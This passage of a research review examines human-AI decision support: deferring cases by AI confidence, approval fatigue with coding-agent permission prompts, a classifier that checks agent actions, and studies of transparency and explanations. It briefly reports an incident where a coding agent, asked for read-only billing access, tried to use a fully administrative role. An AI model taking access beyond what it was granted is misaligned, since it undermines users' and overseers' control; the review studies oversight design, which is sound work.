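They estimated V from 1,501 people who each judged 30 statements. When the AI was completely unsure (x = 50%), people were right 62% of the time. People did better than the AI only when x was between 33% and 69%. At x = 24%, for example, they were right about 73% of the time, compared with 76% for the AI alone. The best design therefore automated every case in which the AI was more than about two-thirds sure.

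A second experiment tested five designs on new participants. The table shows the average time per statement, counting automated statements as zero.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides every case | 73.3% | none |
| People decide every case without the AI's prediction | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide every case with the AI's prediction | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
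| People decide every case with a prediction rounded to one of three values | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its prediction | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest with its prediction | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Splitting the cases between people and the AI was more accurate than leaving them all to either one, and took less than half as much human time as having people decide everything. Most of the gain came from choosing who should decide each case. The best design also showed people the AI's prediction on the uncertain cases, but this added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. A prediction near 50% gives a person little information.

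People underused the AI mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's neglect of the AI's prediction would have raised it by only 0.1. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's prediction was certain than when it was completely uncertain, but the shorter time had only a small effect on the quality of their judgements.

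Professionals may behave differently. The researchers contrast these results with an earlier study in which radiologists judged the value of their own information well but gave too little weight to the AI. The cut-offs of 33% and 69% are therefore specific to these participants and this task. They are also based on weighting both kinds of error equally, so a hospital that considered a missed case of sepsis far worse than a false alarm would need a different measure of success.

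Some organisations will want a person to make every final decision. When participants did this, showing them the AI's prediction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. Rounding the prediction to 24%, 57% or 81% worked just as well. That is encouraging for displays like Sepsis Watch's coloured cards, although participants saw percentages rather than colours.

Asking a person to decide helps less as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues used their estimate of V to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access. The model alone matched 86.4% of the dataset's labels. They predicted that this would fall to 83.0% if people decided every case with the model's help. The best split would send people 13.9% of statements, but this would add only about 0.4 percentage points to the model's result.

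A gain of 0.4 points from reviewing 13.9% of cases means about 35 reviews for each additional correct answer. At 45 seconds each, those reviews would take roughly 26 minutes. Under the cost rule, they would be worthwhile only if avoiding an error were worth more than that much review time. With GPT-4o, the same calculation gives about 15 minutes.

These predictions assume that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. The newer model may also be better than its score suggests, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers examined involved a wrong or ambiguous label in the dataset.

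### Agents that stop to ask

AI agents face the same choice many times an hour. An agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files and running commands, and some of these can do lasting damage. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve each command or file change by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

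Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports usage figures consistent with this. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too, so this figure doesn't prove carelessness. But about 62% of users had either bypassed permissions altogether at some point or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed.

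Anthropic tested more directly whether people read what they approve. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the experiment changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

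With a catch rate this low, the cost rule justifies a review only when an error is much more likely. In the opening example, a 5-minute review that caught 13.6% of errors instead of 80% would be worthwhile only if the chance of error were above 37%. Approving a command takes only seconds, but a coding session can contain dozens of prompts, and each one seems to make the next less effective.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses an AI classifier to check each action. The classifier is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own environment, and to allow the rest. In the experiment, it blocked 937 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the tester approved. The tester blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed, so using both checks would have raised the total to just 943.

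Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default in August 2026. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had no code of their own to lose, so they may have read less carefully than a developer whose company's database was at risk. The report also doesn't give the share of safe commands that the classifier blocked in the experiment, which readers would need to compare the classifier with human reviewers.

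Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Much like Agarwal and colleagues' best design, auto mode has software handle the clear cases, so people see fewer, more doubtful ones. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

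People seem to examine some requests much more closely than others. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users can compare a plan with what they want, while judging a single command often requires technical knowledge and an understanding of the steps around it. Plans also leave more room for differences of taste, so a higher rejection rate doesn't mean that people caught more dangerous actions.

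The difference suggests that an approval request should show what the user asked for beside what the action would do. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. The command might have looked routine to a busy reader. A summary that set "you asked for read-only billing access" beside "this grants control of the whole account" would have made the problem obvious. Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle experiment offers some support, since a description of the piece the AI had actually chosen helped people reject wrong moves without rejecting more of the correct ones.

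The cost rule also applies when an agent decides whether to ask what the user meant, with p as the chance that it has misunderstood the request. If there is a 10% chance of a misunderstanding that would waste an hour, a clear answer saves 6 minutes on average, so a question that takes 2 minutes to answer is worth asking. Stopping to ask is less worthwhile if the user is away and the agent would sit idle until morning. The agent could instead continue with the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer, or ask all its questions before starting. Asking early also means that one answer about the plan can settle many later actions, before a long series of prompts has worn down the user's attention.

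## Confidence and reasons in the control of uncrewed vehicles

Operators of uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles also approve or reject software's proposed plans, often within seconds. Military researchers have studied what to show these operators beside a plan, and some of their experiments varied reasons and confidence separately.

Much of this work builds on a model from the US Army Research Laboratory, set out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). The model divides what a display can show about an AI agent into three levels, based on the perception, comprehension and projection of situation awareness. Level 1 covers the agent's goals, its current state and the action it proposes. Level 2 adds an explanation of the action, giving the agent's reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3, which includes confidence cues, adds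 what the agent expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain the forecasts are.

The table shows how the levels might look on a screen where an operator chooses which of two vehicles to send to a search area. The layout follows an experiment described below, but the figures are invented.

| Level | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| 1. Goals and proposed action | "Plan A: ground vehicle. Plan B: aircraft." Arrival time counts for 80% of the choice |
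| 2. Reasons | Ground vehicle better on time and poorer on fuel; no weather effects counted |
| 3. Forecast | Ground vehicle arrives in 14 minutes, aircraft in 16 |
| 3. Uncertainty | "Somewhat confident" |

Suppose a map on the same screen shows rain on the ground vehicle's route, which will delay it by 4 minutes. The software didn't account for the rain, so it recommends the ground vehicle, which will arrive in 18 minutes, over one that will arrive in 16. An operator who sees only level 1 has to work out both arrival times to discover the mistake. With level 2, the operator can see that the software included no weather effects and compare this with the map. The label "somewhat confident" warns that the plan may be wrong but doesn't show where to look.

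Chen and colleagues don't think every display needs all three levels. When time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. They also don't expect transparency to increase trust in every case, since a display that shows that an agent is unreliable should lower it.

### Adding reasons, then uncertainty

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had people command a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Someone who always accepted the first choice would have been right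 62.5% of the time.

In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) had participants defend a base in a similar task. They changed the interface slightly and separated uncertainty from the other forecasts. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) compares the two experiments.

| | Mercado and colleagues | Stowers and colleagues |
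|---|---|---|
| First display | Goals and plan | Goals, plan and reasons |
| Second display adds | Reasons | Forecasts |
| Third display adds | Forecasts and uncertainty | Uncertainty |
| Best performance | Third display | Third display |
| Response time | No increase | Increased with transparency |
| Workload | No increase | No increase |

Only Mercado and colleagues tested the effect of adding reasons alone, and only Stowers and colleagues did the same for uncertainty. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, Bhaskara (2017) reviewed the early experiments and concluded that information about an agent's reasoning generally improved performance. The case for uncertainty depends more on Stowers and colleagues, whose participants performed best when they saw it. But those participants already had reasons and forecasts, so we can't tell from this experiment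 how uncertainty would affect performance without them.

The uncertainty in these experiments also differed from a confidence cue because it concerned the environment, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed, rather than the chance that the recommendation was right. A note about fog resembles a reason more than a percentage does, because it gives the operator something specific to check.

People didn't always like the extra information, even when it helped. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated an interface based on the three-level model. Performance improved when the display showed uncertainty, but usability seemed to fall. Mercado and colleagues' participants, by contrast, rated the more transparent displays as more usable.

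Two other research programmes found less benefit from extra detail. In one, participants watched for threats in a simulated town while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for a squad. In the 2018 comparison, adding forecasts to a display of the robot's goals and reasons helped participants understand why it acted and predict what it would do. Adding information about uncertainty did not help further. These participants only monitored the robot, so they had no recommendations to accept or reject.

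In the other, participants guided a convoy with help from RoboLeader, an agent that suggested route changes. Some saw only the suggestion, some also saw a reason such as "dense fog ahead", and others saw the reason and how old the information was ("dense fog ahead, 1 hour"). When participants knew little about the alternative route, the reason alone improved their choices and made them less likely to accept suggestions uncritically. Those who also saw the information's age did about as badly as those who saw no reason.

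That result is a reason to be careful with provenance cues. A report's age should help an operator judge it, but "1 hour" is ambiguous without some indication of how quickly fog clears. In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and reasons no longer brought a clear benefit. The reasons seemed to worsen the decisions of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency. If operators can already compare the options, a reason may only give them another argument for accepting the agent's choice.

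### Reasons and confidence in the same experiment

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested reasons and a confidence cue together. Its 131 student participants each completed 200 missions. In each mission, an agent called the Recommender proposed one of two vehicles, and the participant had up to 25 seconds to accept its choice or pick the other. The right choice depended on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect the vehicle, on how important each of these was, and on conditions such as rain. The Recommender was right 75% of the time, and after each mission participants learned whether their choice and the Recommender's had been right.

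Each student did 100 missions with a brief display and 100 with a full display. The brief display showed the proposal and the importance of each factor. The full display also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor, the conditions it had counted, and the scores it had calculated. Because the full display combined reasons with forecasts, any benefit could have come from either.

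The researchers randomly assigned 67 of the students to also see a label describing the Recommender as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The students knew these meant 60% and 90%. The other 64 saw no label. In the table, the share of correct decisions is an average of the two columns before it, with correct advice given three times the weight of incorrect advice because it was three times as common.

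| Display | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions | Time per correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, no label | 85% | 72% | 82% | 11.9 seconds |
| Brief, with label | 87% | 72% | 83% | 11.4 seconds |
| Full, no label | 91% | 73% | 87% | 10.7 seconds |
| Full, with label | 91% | 73% | 87% | 10.7 seconds |

The full display improved people's accuracy and helped them make correct decisions about a second faster on average, even though it gave them more to read. It also slightly lowered the workload they reported. The confidence labels made no significant difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

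Nearly all the improvement from the full display came from students accepting more good advice. The display didn't help them reject bad advice, although it exposed every mistake the Recommender made. If the Recommender missed the rain, for example, its chart had no rain symbol. Students may not have examined the charts closely enough, or they may have noticed an error and doubted that it mattered. The researchers had included harmless errors in some of the correct recommendations, so an error alone didn't justify rejecting a plan.

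The students who saw confidence labels did use them.

| Display and label | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Brief, "somewhat confident" | 85% | 74% |
| Brief, "highly confident" | 89% | 62% |
| Full, "somewhat confident" | 89% | 75% |
| Full, "highly confident" | 93% | 67% |

With the lower confidence label, people rejected more of the Recommender's plans, both good and bad. They were no better at telling good plans from bad than when the label was "highly confident", and they took between half a second and a second longer to decide. The researchers had expected low confidence to prompt people to consult the reasons, which would have made the full display especially useful on those missions, but they found no sign of this.

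### How informative the labels were

These results depend on how much the labels could have helped. In each block of 100 missions, the Recommender's advice fell into four groups:

| Label | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly confident" | 45 | 5 |
| "Somewhat confident" | 30 | 20 |

The labels were perfectly calibrated, since advice with the higher label was right 90% of the time and advice with the lower one 60% of the time. Their discrimination was 0.70, at the bottom of the usual range for language models on factual questions. Even advice with the lower label was more likely to be right than wrong, so a student who couldn't judge the missions should have accepted all the advice.

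But the students could judge missions without the Recommender, and had chosen the right vehicle in about 83% of their 20 initial practice missions. A student at that level could have used their own judgement when the label was "somewhat confident" and accepted the advice when it was "highly confident". If their own judgement was equally accurate under both labels, they would have chosen correctly in (83 + 90) / 2 = 86.5% of missions. That is about as good as students did with the full display, and better than the 83% they reached with the labels and the brief display.

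So the labels could have helped, but only by three or four percentage points, and the experiment could easily have missed a gain that small. The researchers measured how well people told good plans from bad ones with d′, as Bartlett and McCarley did in their experiments with coloured dots. The average was 1.99 without labels and 1.98 with them. The variation between students leaves a margin of about 0.3 in either direction, which is nearly as large as the 0.34 by which the full display raised d′. The test of the full display was also more sensitive, because it compared each student with themselves, while the test of the labels compared two groups.

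The experiment therefore gives good evidence that reasons helped in this task, but much weaker evidence that showing confidence cannot help, because the students never saw a label that meant the advice was probably wrong. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* points to the contrast with McGuirl and Sarter's study of pilots and icing, in which low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it was usually a good policy.

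The students also had only one task and had time to examine every proposal. The researchers suggest that confidence may matter more when operators have other work and can't check every proposal, as in the chemical-plant experiments with graded alarms. An operator who controls several vehicles could use the labels to decide which proposals to examine.

Even without labels, the students' results with the brief display leave it unclear how much the advice helped. They made the right choice in 82% of missions, about the same as in the practice missions they did without the Recommender. The Recommender saved them two or three seconds per decision but didn't clearly make them more accurate until they could see its reasons. They may also have improved with experience after the practice missions, in which case the advice contributed even less.

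### Contrary findings and a wider review

Reasons don't always help people who manage uncrewed vehicles. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found in a similar task that greater transparency made people accept more advice overall, reject wrong advice less often, and distinguish less well between good and bad plans. A display could have this effect if its calculations make a recommendation look carefully reasoned and people don't check them.

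Yet there is some disagreement about what that experiment found. In their review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir describe what appears to be the same study, in which an agent called "the Recommender" offered two plans, and count it among those where transparency improved decisions. They write that no study in their sample reported a decline in decision accuracy. Bhaskara and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to check how often people reject wrong advice, but not firm evidence that showing operators reasons makes their decisions worse.

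The review covers 17 experiments in safety-critical fields, just over half of them military. Its results depend on what the operator had to do:

| Operator's task | Experiments | Effect of greater transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to an agent's proposals | 6 | Generally better decisions, with no added workload; mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise an agent and step in when needed | 5 | Moderate improvement in awareness and performance |
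| Only monitor an agent | 6 | Unclear |

Placing information where operators already look may be important. In two experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, licensed operators of a simulated nuclear plant responded faster when the display showed automatic activity beside the relevant equipment. In a third experiment, separate screens showed what a more independent agent was doing across the whole plant. Operators gained nothing from these screens and detected fewer problems. Because the agent also differed, the separate screens may not have been the only cause.

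Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts, and only four used people trained for the job. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. All the experiments added information cumulatively, so they can't test Chen and colleagues' suggestion that a busy operator could see only the proposed action and its expected outcome, without the reasons.

Trained operators may also have less time than the students did. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues later tested 34 ship navigators with information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system. The 2024 paper lists this study among the studies of experts that generally support transparency, but also cites it when urging care with decisions that must be made quickly.

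### Reasons before and after the mission

Operators could save time by getting the software's reasons before or after a mission, as the National Academies envisage. Before a mission, an operator could learn how the software trades travel time against fuel, which weather conditions it takes into account and which it tends to miss. During the mission, the display could show only the proposed vehicle, the forecast and a confidence cue. Afterwards, the operator could review the software's mistakes for patterns.

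Some evidence suggests that preparation helps, since advance information about the automated aid improved performance in Pharmer and colleagues' ship task. A review after the mission could also teach operators more than the feedback in the 2024 experiment, which showed students whether a recommendation had been right but not why. For example, an operator who learned that the software had missed rain in three of its last five wrong recommendations would know to watch for that error on the next mission.

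But a briefing takes place before the software makes its plan, so it can't explain that plan. The operator can learn from it that the software sometimes misses rain, but not that it has missed the rain on this route. They would have to remember the warning and check the map each time. Removing reasons from the screen might not save time either, since the students in the 2024 experiment decided faster when they saw reasons. Stowers and colleagues found the opposite, so the effect probably depends on the layout and on how much each display adds.

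None of these experiments compared giving operators the same reasons before, during and after a mission. Until one does, a sensible compromise would be to explain the software's general rules in the briefing and show on the screen only what changes from plan to plan, such as the weather conditions used in planning, listed beside a map of the route.

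## Confidence compared with explanations of the model

The reasons that helped people choose between vehicles were mostly facts about the task, such as whether the software had taken the rain into account. Researchers have more often tested explanations of the model itself, which describe how it got from its inputs to its output. These take longer to read than a confidence figure, so a designer needs to know whether they add anything to that figure.

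### Input weights, similar cases and written reasons

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) sorts the explanations people receive with AI advice into input weights, similar cases and counterfactuals, and groups rules with the counterfactuals. Language models can also write reasons in ordinary sentences. The examples in the table are invented.

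| Explanation | Content | Example for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights | How far each input moved the score | "Lactate +15 points, pulse +10 points" |
| Rule | Conditions that settle the output almost regardless of the other inputs | "If lactate is above 4 and pulse above 120, the model predicts sepsis" |
| Similar cases | Past cases that resemble this one | Three earlier patients, two of whom developed sepsis |
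| Counterfactual | A small change in the inputs that would change the output | "With a lactate of 1.5, there would be no alert" |
| Written reasons | A justification in sentences | "The raised lactate and fast pulse suggest that an infection is spreading" |

Input weights are the most common type of explanation. In Fok and Weld's table of 29 tests of explanations, 18 tests used weights of some kind.

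Different methods can give the same measurement different weights. Suppose a model gives a 5% risk of sepsis to a patient with average lactate and pulse, 15% if only the lactate is raised, 10% if only the pulse is, and 30% if both are. Raising the lactate before the pulse adds 10 points, and raising it after the pulse adds 20. The Shapley method averages over the possible orders, which gives lactate 15 points and pulse 10, adding up to the full 25-point rise. TREWS, which replaces one measurement at a time with the average, would give lactate 20 points and pulse 15. Both sets of weights describe the model correctly, but neither shows whether 30% is the right risk for this patient.

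Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls an explanation faithful if it reflects what the model computed, and plausible if it makes sense to a reader. A language model's written reasons can be plausible without being faithful, because the model generates them as text and nothing forces that text to match the computation behind the answer.

### Adding explanations to a confidence figure

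By 2021, several experiments had found that people decide better when an AI explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that the AI in these experiments was much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. An explanation that only persuaded people to accept everything the AI said would therefore have looked helpful.

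Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online, who judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, did the same for 50 book reviews, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants learned after each case whether they had been correct. Those judging reviews earned a bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they couldn't do by accepting all of the AI's answers.

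One group in each task worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases, chosen by software that estimates input weights or by a researcher. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument adapted from a test-preparation book or composed in the same style. Some groups saw an explanation of the AI's first choice only, and others also saw a case for its second choice. An "adaptive" version included the case for the second choice only when the AI's confidence was low. Each group had about 100 people.

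On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was also better than the AI alone. With an explanation of the AI's first choice, they scored 88%. On the other two tasks, the groups with AI advice also did better than both people alone and the AI alone. Explanations did not significantly improve on confidence in any of the three tasks, and explanations chosen or written by a person did no better.

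On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's first choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out in the averages. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on book reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious errors taught them to be wary.

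The adaptive explanations made people agree less with the AI when it was unsure, but did not make their final answers more accurate. The confidence cue in the earlier income experiment had not improved accuracy either.

Explanations also had little room to improve on the confidence figure, which was already informative. On each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews where it was least confident, so it was right on 96% of the more confident half and 72% of the rest. Someone who accepted every answer in the more confident half, and judged the other half without the AI at 82% accuracy, would have averaged (96 + 82) / 2 = 89%, which matches what participants with the confidence figure achieved on beer reviews.

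Every group that saw explanations also saw the AI's confidence, so the experiment measures the effect of adding explanations to confidence. It doesn't test which works better alone. No group saw the AI's answers without its confidence, and the answers themselves may account for much of the seven-point gain on beer reviews.

Participants nevertheless tended to like the best explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive highlights chosen by a researcher rated the AI's assistance as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence. A designer who relied on user ratings would have chosen the highlights without measurably improving accuracy.

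### Adding explanations to an answer alone

Explanations might help more when operators see no confidence figure. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) tested this with 300 people in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* Half predicted incomes from the same census that Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had used, and half predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. In each half, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with a rule that explained it. Everyone judged 50 cases and got feedback after each one.

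The AI was right on about 84% of the incomes, and its predictions made people more accurate. Adding the rule did not significantly improve their accuracy further (p = 0.28). On reoffending, where the AI was right only 69% of the time, neither the prediction nor the rule significantly changed people's accuracy. Only 14 of the 200 people who saw predictions were more accurate than their AI, and ten of them had seen no explanation. With 50 people in each group, this experiment provides better evidence than the nine-person explanation test in the earlier income experiment, though it could still have missed a small benefit.

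In that experiment, different people saw different displays. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead followed the same 27 people through each stage of a decision. Participants had to find the missing panel of a visual pattern. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw either written reasons from a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced another model. They could change their answer at each stage.

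| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanation made people significantly more confident without making them more accurate, much as longer explanations did in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. Participants had already chosen an answer twice by then, which may have made them reluctant to change it again. But they had plenty of room to improve, since the researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time.

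Cohen and colleagues then gave similar puzzles to 100 new people in five groups of 20. One group worked alone, and the other four had help from an AI that was right on six of the ten puzzles. The group working alone scored 24.6%, and the groups with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them. The group that saw the AI's probability for each possible answer scored highest and corrected 37.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 16.2% for the group that saw written reasons. This difference is suggestive at best (p = 0.055 across the four groups), and the probabilities and written reasons came from different AI models, whose mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot.

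Participants did not use all the information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues considered a rule under which software would accept the AI's answer whenever its top choice was sufficiently more probable than its second, and otherwise keep the participant's answer. This rule would have achieved 69.5% accuracy, nine points higher than the participants did. The researchers calculated this after the experiment and did not test the rule on new people.

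An experiment on cyberattacks against drones had a similar result. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people to check 20 alerts from an intrusion detector that was right on 14 of them. People who saw only the detector's verdict were right 62% of the time, those who also had a dashboard of explanations 74%, and those who could question a chatbot about the alert 71%. Accepting every verdict would have scored 70%. Explanations also made people more likely to abandon correct judgements. When participants were right at first and the detector was wrong, they stuck with their judgement 57% of the time with no explanation, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the chatbot.

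The paper calls its participants operators, but they needed only experience with AI or machine learning, and nothing in the paper indicates that they flew drones or worked in security. The study therefore can't show how working operators would respond. It also can't show whether the detector's confidence would have helped, because the researchers deliberately chose alerts on which that confidence was a poor guide to whether the detector was right.

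### When written reasons helped

Cohen and colleagues' last experiment supports the opposite conclusion. Eighty people each answered ten logic questions from the law school test, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, and OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 produced everything else.

| What came with the AI's answer | Accepted correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
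|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the language model's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and were the only group to outperform the AI. About two-thirds of their advantage over people who saw only answers came from accepting more of the AI's correct advice. They also corrected more of its mistakes, and it is rare in this research for people to improve at both.

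It is unclear why the language model's explanations worked so much better than the expert ones. The expert explanations were at most two sentences long, and a researcher had written one in support of every option, including the wrong ones. They may therefore have made wrong answers sound as reasonable as right ones, whereas a model's attempt to justify its own mistake may contain a visible gap. Each group had only 20 people, so the result needs repeating. The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, which suggests that one set was copied by mistake.

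*AI, Take the Wheel* by Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) reports on two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with AI systems that other competitors had built. On one type of question, a team first gave its own answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates with their confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The first answers were right 42.8% of the time and the final ones 81.7%. Someone who always picked the better of the two AI answers would have scored 77.6%.

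One question asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI teammate reasoned correctly but miscounted, and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence and clearly explained why. A player who relied on the confidence figures would have chosen carbon, but could have seen that nitrogen was right by reading the explanations and counting the elements.

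When the players and the AI systems disagreed, choosing by stated confidence did little better than chance. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues in the question. However, players favoured explanations with quotations and familiar wording, while correct answers more often came with explanations that showed an understanding of the question and coherent reasoning. Support from evidence in the question was the only feature that ranked among the six best predictors of both players' choices and correctness.

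Gor and colleagues observed these decisions but did not vary the explanations, so systems that cited clues may also have been better in other ways. The test also put confidence at a disadvantage, because each team had built its system separately and nothing ensured that 93% from one system indicated a higher chance of being right than 87% from another. The study is good evidence against comparing uncalibrated figures from different systems, but weaker evidence about a single system whose confidence developers have checked.

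In fact-checking, access to the evidence mattered more than the AI's explanation of it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims with an AI's verdict, its certainty and two documents it had used. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Participants could use the AI's verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

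Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people used the verdict. Across all groups, they used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. But people read less when they had an explanation. Without one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% of those given the two kinds of explanation. The explanations apparently replaced some of the reading without making people better or worse at judging the AI.

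The certainty figure couldn't have helped in this experiment, because the researchers chose claims so that high certainty was equally common among correct and wrong verdicts. Participants still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the others, another case of people taking a confidence cue at face value.

### Results across many experiments

Experiments differ in many ways, so it helps to pool their results. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

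Neither showing the AI's confidence nor adding an explanation significantly affected these results. Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people alone outperformed the AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers shift their attention from confidence and explanations to the type of task and the division of work.

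The analysis is weaker evidence against confidence cues than it may seem. It compares experiments that showed the AI's confidence with experiments that didn't, and these also differed in tasks, participants and AI systems. Those differences could easily hide a modest benefit. The analysis also treats all confidence cues alike, although a cue with good discrimination should help much more than one without it.

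Haag's meta-analysis of 27 articles measures more directly what explanations add, comparing AI advice with and without them across 7,706 participants. The average gain from explanations was small, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation made no significant difference, so there is no general reason to prefer showing similar cases to showing input weights, or the reverse.

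The gains may be small because participants rarely get the chance to learn how useful an explanation is. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that only ten included conditions with feedback on the correct answers. When people had explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. When people had both, the pair did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero.

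The pattern is plausible, since feedback could teach an operator which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. But only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and no experiment deliberately varied feedback. The results also measure how well people and the AI performed together, not how much the explanation contributed. Bansal and colleagues' participants outperformed the AI when they had feedback and explanations, but also when they had feedback and only a confidence figure. Alufaisan and colleagues also gave feedback and found no clear benefit from explanations, so feedback alone doesn't make an explanation useful.

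### The cost of checking

Fok and Weld's condition, that an explanation must let the person verify the AI's answer, closely fits their table of past experiments. In 21 of the 29 tests, the explanation didn't allow this, and the person and AI together never outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. In the five tests where it did, the pair always outperformed both. In the other three, the pair outperformed both without verification, but people achieved this with the AI's answer and confidence alone.

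The fit may be too neat, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. Weld's 2021 paper with Bansal classified one of the five successes, a quiz experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber, as a case where the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together.

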